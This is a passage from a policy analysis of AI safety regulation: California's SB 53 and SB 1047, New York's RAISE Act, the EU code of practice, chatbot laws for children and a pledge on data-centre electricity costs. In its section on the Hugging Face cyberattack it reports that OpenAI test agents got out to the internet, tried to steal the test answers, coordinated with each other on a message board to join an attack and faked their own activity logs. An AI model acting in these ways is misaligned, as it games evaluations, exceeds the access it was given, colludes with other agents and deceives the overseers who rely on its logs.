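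SB 53 requires a company to publish a framework describing how it approaches ten topics, such as setting risk thresholds, securing model weights and responding to incidents, but sets no minimum standard for those approaches. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also requires the company to "comply with" its framework, so breaking it can now lead to a fine. The company can still weaken the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It can also keep the framework separate from its better-known policies, as Anthropic did when it published a document for SB 53 in December 2025. California therefore cannot necessarily enforce a promise in Anthropic's general safety policy.

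SB 53's fines are also much smaller than those in SB 1047. For a model that cost $1 billion in computing to train, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $100 million for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat. SB 53 caps the fine at $1 million, whatever the model cost.

### How each side used the promises

In 2024 Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, cited the companies' voluntary commitments more than the bill's opponents did. If the commitments had forestalled the bill, its opponents should have cited them as a reason to reject it. When OpenAI criticized the bill, Wiener replied that it only asked large developers to test their models for catastrophic risks, as they had already committed to do. He understated the bill, which also required annual audits and a way to shut models down, neither of which any company had promised.

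In its letter opposing the bill, OpenAI argued mainly that Congress should set the rules and that a state law could drive engineers and companies out of California. Anthropic first asked for changes and got several, including limits on the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred. In August 2024 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Amodei pointed out that some companies had no safety policy, that others were vague about theirs, and that nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its tests. Like Alcoa on climate, Anthropic had taken voluntary steps and wanted its competitors held to similar ones.

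In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied strict standards even to the most basic uses of a large model. He did not mention the companies' commitments, and he wrote that "Safety protocols must be adopted" and that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

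Newsom may have had other reasons too. The San Francisco Public Press reports that 165 companies and organisations had registered opposition to the bill. Eight of California's members of Congress also wrote to him and called the bill's concerns "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Still, if he had thought voluntary commitments made a law unnecessary, he could easily have said so, as British ministers did that year.

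Newsom then asked a group of experts to recommend a better approach. Their June 2025 report proposed to "trust but verify". As Ziosi (2026) describes it in *Trust but Verify*, companies design their own safety practices, because they have most of the technical knowledge, and disclose enough evidence for the government to check their claims.

Some of the experts' evidence came from the companies. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, quotes the report as finding that developers' own reporting showed "concerning capability jumps across threat categories". In Lyon's account, a company's voluntary action helps a regulator by revealing what a rule would cost. In this case, voluntary reporting also gave legislators a reason to want a rule.

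SB 53 began in early 2025 as largely a whistleblower bill, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. In July, Senator Scott Wiener added the duties to publish safety information, and his office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* explains that he drew on the experts' recommendations. The law's opening findings state that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the publication of frameworks as a best practice, but that reporting had to be mandatory because not every developer reported enough to protect the public. Wiener's office said that the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments".

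This evidence is as direct as Germany's explanation of its law on hate speech, which also cited the shortcomings of a voluntary promise.

### The last weeks before passage

Legislators weakened SB 53 considerably between July and September. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists a dozen ways they narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. They removed whistleblower protection for contractors and independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They also let companies send the state confidential summaries of risk assessments for models used only internally, instead of publishing the assessments.

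Another late change narrowed the duty to report stolen model weights. The July version required a company to report a theft that could lead to safety risks, while the final version requires a report only if the theft results in death or injury, when it may be too late to prevent the harm.

Wiener's communications director told the San Francisco Public Press that the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. His staff would not say who had asked for which change. The experts' report was not a reason to drop the audits, since outside assessment was one of its main recommendations. There is also no sign that a legislator gave up the audits because companies had promised to test their models. Ordinary lobbying and the risk of a second veto are more likely explanations.

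OpenAI tried to use a voluntary step as a substitute for the law. In August 2025 it wrote to Newsom that California should treat a company as complying with state rules if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law contains only a much narrower version, under which state officials may accept a federal standard for reporting incidents in place of California's if it is at least as strict. OpenAI's existing agreement to let a federal agency test its models would not qualify.

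Anthropic supported SB 53, while several industry groups opposed it or asked for more changes. The Assembly passed the bill by 57 votes to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8.

### New York moves towards California

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, on the condition that legislators amend it. She said New York's law would build on California's.

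| | As passed in June 2025 | As amended |
|---|---|---|
| Which developers | Those that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train large models | Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No such ban |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 if people are in imminent danger |
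| Maximum fine | $10 million, or $30 million for repeats | $1 million, or $3 million for repeats |

Earlier drafts also included independent audits and whistleblower protections, but legislators dropped them. The amended act is still somewhat stricter than California's, with a shorter deadline for reporting most incidents and higher fines for repeat violations. It takes effect in January 2027.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect". Once California had settled on a disclosure-focused law, New York's bill and a similar one in Massachusetts quickly moved in the same direction. Companies would rather follow one set of rules than several, and a governor who copies an existing law can reasonably say that it won't drive business to the other state. The concessions Wiener made to pass California's bill therefore also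 weakened the law in New York, where legislators had already passed a stronger bill.

### The EU's code of practice

In the EU the legal duties came first. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them against cyberattacks. The Act describes these duties only in broad terms, so the code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out in detail how a company can meet them.

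Under the code, a developer writes a safety framework that defines levels of risk and decides in advance which level would be unacceptable, then sends it to the Commission's AI Office. Before releasing a model, the developer must also submit a report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. Much of this resembles what companies promised in Seoul, and CSIS cites a 2025 study by Oxford researchers that found the code overlaps heavily with the companies' published frameworks. The main change is that the developer now has to justify its decisions to a regulator that can fine it.

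The code goes further than company practice in some areas. Signatories must consider whether a model could manipulate people on a large scale, a risk that the American state laws leave out. They must report incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. They must also bring in outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. Industry groups complained that the rule on evaluators went beyond the act. The exceptions weakened the rule, but it stayed in the code, while California and New York dropped their audit requirements.

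The EU's rules also cover more models because their stricter duties start at 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American threshold. According to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that only three models, from xAI and OpenAI, had passed 10<sup>26</sup>, and that about 15 more were between the two thresholds. These estimates are uncertain because developers often keep their computing figures secret. If they are right, SB 53's main duties cover fewer companies than the five that the San Francisco Public Press listed (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI).

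Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that had signed the code by August 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the act's duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign. Companies that did not sign must still follow the act, but they have to persuade the Commission that their own methods are adequate, while signatories can cite the code to show compliance.

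The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until a year later. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. Four months is too short to judge enforcement. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission took almost two years from opening its case against X to imposing a fine. At that pace, an investigation opened in August 2026 would end in mid-2028.

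### A cyberattack below the reporting threshold

The attack on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 was an early test of California's law. OpenAI was testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks when they gained access to the internet and tried to steal the answers. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board where agents were leaving each other notes, and that 700 joined the attack.

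At a hearing in August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report. Nobody had been hurt, which ruled out most of the law's definitions of a critical incident. But one definition covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. The agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. SB 53 exempts deception during a test designed to provoke it, but this was a test of hacking ability, so a stricter regulator might have argued that OpenAI had to report the incident.

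Wiener, who was running for Congress at the time, said he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. The bill's text gives him a good case, because it required a report whenever a model acted without a user asking it to and demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The July version of SB 53 might not have helped as much, because the most criticized change concerned stolen weights.

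The public learned about the attack because OpenAI disclosed it and let outsiders investigate. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, published a report in late August. But OpenAI limited them to 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities as early as May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. SB 1047's annual audits would have checked whether a company was following its safety plan, and the attorney general could have asked to see the full results.

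Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the attack. In August Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. Incident reports are confidential, and the state does not have to publish its first summary of them until January 2027.

### Did the promises help the law or limit it?

On an optimistic reading, voluntary frameworks made SB 53 possible. A company that already publishes a framework has to change little to comply with a law requiring one, and it benefits if its competitors have to publish theirs too. Newsom had also asked for evidence-based rules, and companies had shown that they could publish frameworks without obvious harm to their business.

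On the pessimistic reading, the frameworks limited what the law could require. CSIS finds that the strictest state proposals failed and that modest ones "that mirror industrial practice" became law. This would be expected if the results of Dana and Nadler's experiments and of Malhotra's both hold, since corporate action would then make it easier to write existing practice into law and harder to pass anything stronger.

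However, SB 53 includes fines, whistleblower protections and compulsory incident reports, none of which the companies had promised. SB 1047 is stronger evidence against the pessimistic reading. Both houses of California's legislature passed it more than a year after the White House commitments and three months after the Seoul ones, so the promises had evidently not convinced most legislators that a strict law was unnecessary. Newsom vetoed the bill, but he didn't cite the promises as a reason.

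California and New York had retreated on independent audits, but Illinois then went beyond existing practice by requiring them in its law, SB 315. Auditors can face penalties if they fail in their duties. By October 2026, all three states' laws were in force or awaiting their start dates. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares them. A similar bill in Michigan would require audits, but it was not close to passing when CSIS wrote about it in June.

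The limit has begun to change in California as well, more because of the cyberattack than because of any new or broken promise. In August OpenAI said that SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*), should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, which revived parts of the bill he had vetoed (LAist, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). In December a new bill, the Assure Act, proposed placing outside safety auditors in major AI companies and extending the state's rules to more of them (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*).

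The voluntary frameworks probably did more to help these laws pass than to weaken them. The companies' lobbying and Newsom's veto account for most of the weakening, and both could have happened without the commitments signed in Seoul. The frameworks did, however, give Newsom and Hochul a modest alternative to the stricter bills, which may be why New York dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models.

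That ban would have written into law the most demanding of the Seoul commitments, not to deploy a model whose risks a company cannot make tolerable. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding security flaws in software. As CSIS points out, no authority could have compelled that decision, and another company might have released the model to the public. California can fine a developer that breaks its own framework, but it cannot stop the developer from writing a framework that allows such a release.

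## Chatbot protections for children

California has been stricter about chatbots that talk to children than about frontier AI. The chatbot law that Governor Newsom signed in September 2026 requires independent audits and lets some harmed families sue, while SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, does neither. A year earlier, Newsom had vetoed a tougher chatbot bill, which OpenAI had lobbied against. OpenAI supported the new one, which drew on a ballot measure the company had helped propose.

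### A year of lawsuits, safeguards and bills

On 26 August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide that April, brought the first wrongful-death suit against OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had discouraged him from turning to his family and advised him on how to end his life. A similar case was already under way against Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, over the death of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III in Florida.

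| Date | What companies did | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| 2 September 2025 | OpenAI announced parental controls | |
| 11 September | | The FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they protect children |
| 16 September | OpenAI said it would estimate users' ages | Senators heard from bereaved parents, including Adam's father |
| 13 October | | Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064 |
| 28 October | | Senators introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors |
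| 29 October | Character.AI said it would end open-ended chat for minors | |
| 9 December | | 42 attorneys general asked 13 companies for safeguards |
| January 2026 | Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with families, and OpenAI joined a ballot measure | Kentucky sued Character.AI |
| June | | Florida sued OpenAI |
| 18 August | OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens | |
| 10 September | | Newsom signed Adam's Law |
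| 14 October | | Eight more states sued OpenAI |

OpenAI announced its parental controls a week after the Raines sued, and it announced its plan to estimate users' ages on the day of the Senate hearing. Parents could link their account to a teenager's, switch off features such as memory, and receive a notice if the system detected acute distress. Meta, Snap, Google and xAI also added protections for young users, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026).

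California's legislators still went ahead with SB 243, a bill by the Democratic senator Steve Padilla. It covers companion chatbots, meaning systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. The definition includes some general-purpose chatbots. Companies must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a minor, they must also disclose that the chatbot is AI, suggest a break every three hours and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. People harmed by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

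AB 1064, by the Democratic Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have kept minors from using any companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence, or have sexually explicit conversations with them. Newsom objected that the bill could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on these products for minors, and promised to work on a new bill that built on SB 243.

Lobbying is a better explanation for Newsom's veto of AB 1064 than the companies' new safeguards, which he did not cite. According to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*, OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed the bill along with other industry groups. In *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025), Common Sense Media, the child advocacy group that sponsored the bill, blamed a "multimillion-dollar pressure campaign". SB 243 probably also made the veto easier,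 because Newsom could sign one child safety bill on the day he rejected another.

### Character.AI's ban and settlements

Character.AI made the largest concession of any company. By late November 2025 it had barred minors from open-ended chat with its characters, which was the main reason to use the app. But the ban applied only to its own app, so young users could move to a competitor. The GUARD Act would have imposed much the same ban on every company.

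In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle lawsuits by families in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas. Google was a defendant because it had hired Character.AI's founders and licensed its technology. The companies did not disclose the terms, including how much they paid.

The settlements did remove a chance to clarify the law. The defendants in the Setzer case had argued that a chatbot's output is protected speech, and in May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss the claims on that ground. A trial and an appeal could have produced a ruling that other courts had to follow. Another company can still raise the same defence, and legislators still don't know how far they can regulate what a chatbot tells a child. Anthropic's copyright settlement had a similar effect on the law of AI training.

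Despite the uncertainty, Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI on 8 January, a day after news of the settlements, and Padilla introduced a new chatbot bill in February.

### Two ballot measures become one

Californians can pass a law by popular vote, without the governor's consent. A week after Newsom's veto, Common Sense Media filed a ballot proposal that reused much of AB 1064, according to MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*. ArcaMax reported that the proposal would have required the state to assess the risks of AI products and identify those "unacceptable" for children.

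OpenAI filed a rival proposal that largely reflected existing law, CalMatters reported. Under both texts, the measure with more "yes" votes would prevail. OpenAI could therefore defeat Common Sense's proposal without voters rejecting it, as long as its own milder version got more votes. In the 2026 poll on data centres, a moderate alternative drew support away from a ban, which suggests why this might have worked.

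On 9 January 2026 the two sides replaced both proposals with the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. In its announcement, Common Sense Media (2026) listed age checks, parental controls, a ban on advertising aimed at children, and rules against fostering emotional dependence or simulating romance. Ballotpedia's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media announce joint California ballot initiative* adds independent audits, which auditors would report to the attorney general, and limits on selling minors' data.

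OpenAI thus accepted much more than existing law required. It also planned to spend at least $10 million to get the measure onto the ballot, according to a news report republished by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. According to the same report, Common Sense gave up a ban on phones in schools and a clause that would have let parents and children sue large AI companies over harm from chatbots.

Losing the right to sue mattered more, because an attorney general has limited staff and many other duties, while a bereaved family has a strong reason to pursue a case. Other child safety groups attacked the joint measure for this kind of weakness. Two of them argued in a letter to lawmakers, reported by LAist, that the measure would shield technology companies from accountability. Another group, Children Now, complained of "numerous loopholes" and serious limits on enforcement. In March a coalition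 published an open letter against letting OpenAI write its own regulations.

Common Sense and OpenAI then put the measure on hold, and Californians never voted on it. So far, OpenAI appears to have forestalled binding rules, because it persuaded its most prominent critic to drop a strict proposal for a weaker one, and then neither went ahead.

But the other groups could still get a law without paying for a ballot campaign, because Newsom had publicly promised to work on a bill and three legislators were ready to write one. In the bargaining model, splitting a coalition works only if the remaining members can't afford to continue alone, and continuing cost these groups little.

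### How the joint measure became Adam's Law

Padilla had introduced SB 1119 on 17 February, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026). By 25 March, a week after the coalition's open letter, the bill included risk assessments, independent audits and a right for families to sue. Buffy Wicks, who had negotiated the Google news deal, and Bauer-Kahan became its joint authors. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that SB 1119 and a parallel bill were meant to build on the framework in the ballot measure, which is direct evidence that OpenAI's concession helped to shape a binding rule.

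Early versions of SB 243 required audits, but legislators removed the requirement after companies complained about the cost and about revealing trade secrets. When SB 1119 restored it, the industry group TechNet objected again. OpenAI, however, had already endorsed audits in the joint measure and supported them in the bill, which made it harder to argue that they were unworkable.

TechNet also argued that SB 243 had only just taken effect, so legislators had no evidence on whether it was working. One would expect a weak law to forestall a stronger one through arguments like this, but it persuaded very few legislators. The Senate passed SB 1119 by 39 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 64 to 4.

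Adam's parents had campaigned for protections that August, as CBS News' *California family pushes for AI chatbot protections after son's death* reported. The law is named after him.

Adam's Law repeals SB 243's special rules for minors and replaces them with much more detailed ones. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that a company can no longer avoid its duties by not knowing a user's age. It must determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. A company that excludes minors only has to check ages and publish how it does so. Most of the duties begin on 1 July 2027.

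Legislators also weakened the bill over the summer. The comparison below draws on the committee's July analysis, the official summaries collected by CalMatters (2026), Eichen and Leong's reading of the final text, and the bill authors' California State Senate press release, *A Victory for Children*.

| | Bill in July 2026 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | Every year | Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot |
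| Audit reports | Auditors send all of them to the attorney general | The attorney general can request one for cause |
| Warning parents | Within 12 hours of a substantial risk of harm | For an imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, warn a linked parent or connect the child to a crisis line |
| Lawsuits by families | Over any violation that causes actual harm, with punitive damages | Over violations of four kinds of duty, including crisis referrals and harmful outputs |

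On 17 August legislators added a general duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of harm to minors, but they removed it 11 days later. SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act contained similar duties, and neither duty survived.

The final changes to the bill came on Friday 28 August, the same date as OpenAI's letter supporting it. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*, citing Politico, reports that OpenAI's chief executive tried to reach the governor that week. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two spoke directly, and nobody has shown that Altman obtained any particular change. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) describes sometimes heated negotiations between OpenAI and the bill's authors. An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were "equally involved".

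The companies may well have given their support in exchange for a weaker bill. Even so, the law is stronger than the joint measure in one important respect, because it gives families a right to sue that Common Sense had been willing to give up.

### OpenAI's case for its protections

In its letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2026) argued that Adam's Law builds on the company's products, its earlier policy principles and the joint ballot measure. ChatGPT for Teens automatically applies to anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17 or whom the system estimates to be under 18. It has stricter limits on subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders and violence, and it offers quiet hours and reminders to take breaks. OpenAI's rules for its models forbid romantic conversations with minors and any claim that ChatGPT is human or sentient.

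OpenAI also argues that some restrictions could make teenagers less safe. It says nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it in a given week for learning, finding information, building skills or getting things done. O'Leary (2026), in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, argues that remembering earlier conversations helps the system recognise worrying patterns. This is plausible, since a troubling message may look harmless on its own. But memory also makes a chatbot feel more like a friend, and Adam's Law switches off long-term memory for children by default.

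OpenAI's figures don't show how well its protections work. A teenager may use ChatGPT for homework one day and in a crisis another, and the homework use doesn't show how the system handles a crisis. Independent audits should provide better evidence, but the public may not see them. The attorney general can request a report only with cause and must keep it confidential.

O'Leary justified California's law partly by citing "the absence of federal action". A year earlier, OpenAI had opposed state AI laws and backed a single national approach. It may have changed its mind because a state law was coming anyway. It also had a commercial reason to want a law that also covered its competitors, as Alcoa did on climate. OpenAI had already built many of the required features, while the American Innovators Network, which represents startups, complained that risk assessments and audits would be disproportionately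 expensive for small companies.

### The attorneys general go to court

In December 2025, 42 attorneys general asked AI companies for voluntary measures, including outside audits, public records of incidents, and clear warnings to users. In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own state courts. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that all but Arizona's are Republicans, whereas the legislators who wrote California's law are Democrats.

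Eight states suing OpenAI allege that the company designed ChatGPT to win users' trust and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026), the states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards.

AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports that the states are relying on consumer protection laws. These laws forbid companies to mislead customers, so a company's own safety claims could be used as evidence against it. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused OpenAI of claiming that ChatGPT is safe when it gives dangerous advice. A voluntary commitment can thus become partly enforceable once a company advertises it. But companies may respond by promising less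 or describing their safeguards more vaguely.

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading" protections for different ages, which many other AI products lacked, and that it would add more. It also said it wanted to work with states on policies "that apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company". That is a fair point, since a court order against OpenAI would not protect a child who uses another chatbot. But it is also convenient for a defendant, because new rules for the whole industry would not compensate people whom ChatGPT had already harmed.

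Similar suits against Meta have brought in $942 million, so states also have a financial reason to sue. If OpenAI settles, the terms will matter more than the total, because a fixed sum, unlike the tobacco payments, would not give states a stake in the product's future sales.

### Did the safeguards reduce the pressure?

There is little sign that companies' protections for children reduced pressure for binding rules. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens less than two weeks before California's legislature passed SB 1119 and eight weeks before the eight states sued. No sponsor appears to have withdrawn a chatbot bill because companies had acted. Congress had not passed the GUARD Act by the end of August 2026, but it had passed few AI laws of any kind, and there is no evidence that parental controls were the reason.

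The Setzer and Raine families sued before the main safeguards existed, and the states sued after California had passed its second law, so product changes did not simply move the dispute from legislatures to courts. Different officials used whichever powers they had. An attorney general, for example, can bring a consumer protection case without waiting for a legislative majority.

The safeguards helped supply the standard that California then required of everyone. OpenAI had shown that a large company could offer parental controls and estimate ages, and Character.AI had shown that one could exclude minors from its main product. But later laws also drew on AB 1064, a vetoed bill that Bauer-Kahan had introduced in February 2025, months before OpenAI announced parental controls. The legislators who wrote Adam's Law credit AB 1064 for the provision on liability for harmful outputs. The Assembly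 committee noted that New York's legislature also passed a bill in 2026 that built on AB 1064's language.

Child safety is also an unusually easy subject for legislation. Congress has passed a privacy law for children but never a general one. When President Trump called in December 2025 for federal preemption of state AI laws, he exempted those that protect children. A company that faces grieving parents and a nearly unanimous legislature has little chance of stopping a law by offering parental controls, so it has more reason to help write the law. Companies may find it easier to forestall rules where victims are harder to identify.

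## Promises to pay for data centre electricity

In March 2026 seven technology companies promised at the White House that their data centres would not raise other people's electricity bills. Eight months later, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and the industry lost all but one. Companies might have expected a promise to work better here than on chatbots, because bereaved families had campaigned for the chatbot laws, while a data centre adds a small amount to each of millions of bills.

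### How a data centre can raise other people's bills

Utilities usually recover the cost of power plants and lines from all their customers, through rates that state regulators approve. This is reasonable when new equipment serves everyone, but a large data centre can use as much power as a city, so a utility may build mainly for one customer while the others share the cost. Martin and Peskoe (2025) argue in *Extracting Profits from the Public* that utilities can even fund discounts for technology companies this way.

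A cancelled project can be worse for other customers. Suppose a utility with a million other customers spends $600 million on equipment for a data centre, and the owner then cancels the project. Unless a contract makes the owner pay anyway, regulators may let the utility charge each of those customers $600.

Data centres also raise the price of reserving power in advance. PJM, which runs the grid for 13 states and Washington, D.C., holds auctions that pay power plants to be available in future years. When expected demand grows faster than supply, the price rises for every buyer. The trade publication Utility Dive reported that PJM's independent market monitor attributed $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion cost of the July 2026 auction to data centres. Some of those data centres may never be built. According to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Watchdog* (2026), the monitor found that speculative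 forecasts had raised prices in an earlier auction by 61 percent, compared with 4 percent for data centres already running or committed.

However, data centres don't always make electricity more expensive. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), by the consultancy E3, found that the largest price increases were in states such as California and New York, where demand had fallen. A big customer can lower other people's rates if it pays enough towards costs the utility would have had anyway. The effect on other customers therefore depends largely on how utilities divide the costs, which the companies' promises were about.

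### What the companies promised

Microsoft promised in January 2026 to pay rates that would cover the cost of serving its data centres, and Anthropic made a similar promise in February. On 4 March Microsoft joined six other companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI) in signing the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). It contains five promises, none enforceable without a further agreement or rule.

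| Promise | What could make it enforceable |
|---|---|
| "Build, bring, or buy" enough new power for their data centres | Contracts for new plants, or grid rules that require them |
| Pay for all the grid upgrades they need | State rate decisions and federal rules on transmission costs |
| Negotiate separate rates, and pay them "whether they use the electricity or not" | A regulated rate or contract with minimum payments |
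| Hire and train local people | An agreement with the town or county |
| Offer backup power during shortages "whenever possible" | An agreement with the grid operator |

The pledge sets no deadline or penalty and names nobody to check compliance. Even so, the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026) described the companies as guaranteeing that data centres would not raise household electricity costs. At the signing, xAI added a more specific promise to develop 1.2 gigawatts of power as the main supply for its supercomputer.

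Officials presented the pledge as an alternative to a stricter rule. The White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026) quotes Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, calling it "a much better approach" than Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on new data centres. Senator Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, said the pledge "solves the problem the people were worried about".

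In July Trump widened the pledge to nearly 200 more parties, including utilities and developers. The White House said the pledge now covered 80 percent of the power delivered to American homes and businesses (Boak, 2026, *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills*). Twenty-three governors, all Republicans, agreed to carry out its principles "to the greatest extent possible in our respective positions" (White House, 2026, *Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, addendum). These additions made the pledge very broad, and in Malhotra's experiments breadth reduced support for regulation the most.

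### From promises to regulated rates

The promise to negotiate separate rates was the easiest to make binding, because regulators in many states were already setting such rates. A large-load tariff sets a utility's rates and conditions for very large users, often including a minimum payment. By the end of March 2026, regulators had approved 51 such tariffs and related rules, and another 26 were pending, according to the NC Clean Energy Technology Center's *U.S. Data Center Gold Rush Drives Surge in New Utility Tariffs*. Utility Dive reports that regulators approved 29 in 2025 and 14 in the seven years before that, so most of the approved tariffs are older than the pledge.

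Some states had also passed laws. McWard (2026), in *Data Centers Electricity Payments*, lists 2025 laws in Minnesota and Oregon that put large users in a separate class of customers, and a New Jersey bill that the governor vetoed. *Ratepayer Protection Act Remarks* (2026), from the office of the Florida Democrat Kathy Castor, describes Virginia's tariff as making data centres cover 85 percent of the cost of new grid capacity.

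State legislatures kept advancing bills after the companies signed. On 23 March Oklahoma's House voted 92 to 2 for a bill to protect other electricity customers, according to the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *House Advances Rep. Boles' Bill to Protect Ratepayers* (2026). Pennsylvania House Democrats' *Pennsylvania House passes Matzie bill to protect utility consumers* reports that Pennsylvania's House passed a bill with the same aim the next day. If the pledge reduced the pressure on state legislators, it did not do so quickly.

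Binding rates can change what companies do. After Ohio's regulators approved a data centre tariff in 2025, the utility AEP Ohio halved its forecast of demand from large users, Energy Central reports. Developers have less reason to reserve power for a project they may not build if they have to pay for the power even when they don't use it. Experts told Utility Dive that it was too early to know whether the tariffs were working as intended.

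State tariffs also can't prevent all the increases. David Lapp, who represents Maryland's utility customers, told PJM's board in May that wholesale costs, which the states don't control, make up about 55 to 70 percent of bills in the region. He added that Marylanders were bearing $2 billion of the cost of recent transmission projects, most of them for data centres in other states (Lapp 2026, *PJM Board of Managers Annual Meeting*). A company can pay everything its utility charges and still raise its neighbours' bills, because its demand pushes up the auction price for everyone.

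Joseph Bowring, the market monitor's head, concluded that companies could not meet the pledge under PJM's current rules. He wanted data centres to arrange their own supply or buy it in a separate auction. Lapp showed the board the text of the pledge and said it "needs implementation". He used the companies' promise to demand a binding rule, as California's legislators did with AI safety frameworks.

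### A weak bill fails in Congress

The pledge also led to a federal bill, the Ratepayer Protection Act. Its sponsor, the Colorado Republican Gabe Evans, said the bill "codifies President Trump's ratepayer protection pledge" (Broadband Breakfast, *House Committee Approves Package to Address Data Centers’ Growing Energy Demands*). The House passed it in September by 417 votes to 3 (Center for Data Innovation, *Ratepayer Protection Act Should Apply to All Large Electricity Users*, 2026).

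The bill would have required state regulators only to consider making users of 100 megawatts or more pay the full cost of the upgrades they needed, and regulators could have decided against it. Analysts quoted in *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* (Howland, 2026) said the bill would "largely reinforce" what states were already doing.

Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, blocked quick passage and offered a bill that would have made large users pay. Roll Call's *Ratepayer bill aimed at data center buildout blocked in Senate* (2026) quotes him asking for "real legislation, with real teeth" instead of voluntary pledges. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, then blocked Heinrich's bill. On 30 September the Senate voted 57 to 43 in favour of advancing the House version, short of the 60 votes needed. Only four Democrats supported it (Boudreaux,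 2026, *U.S. Senate tanks bill meant to shield Americans*), and Senator Dick Durbin called it a "Big Tech distraction".

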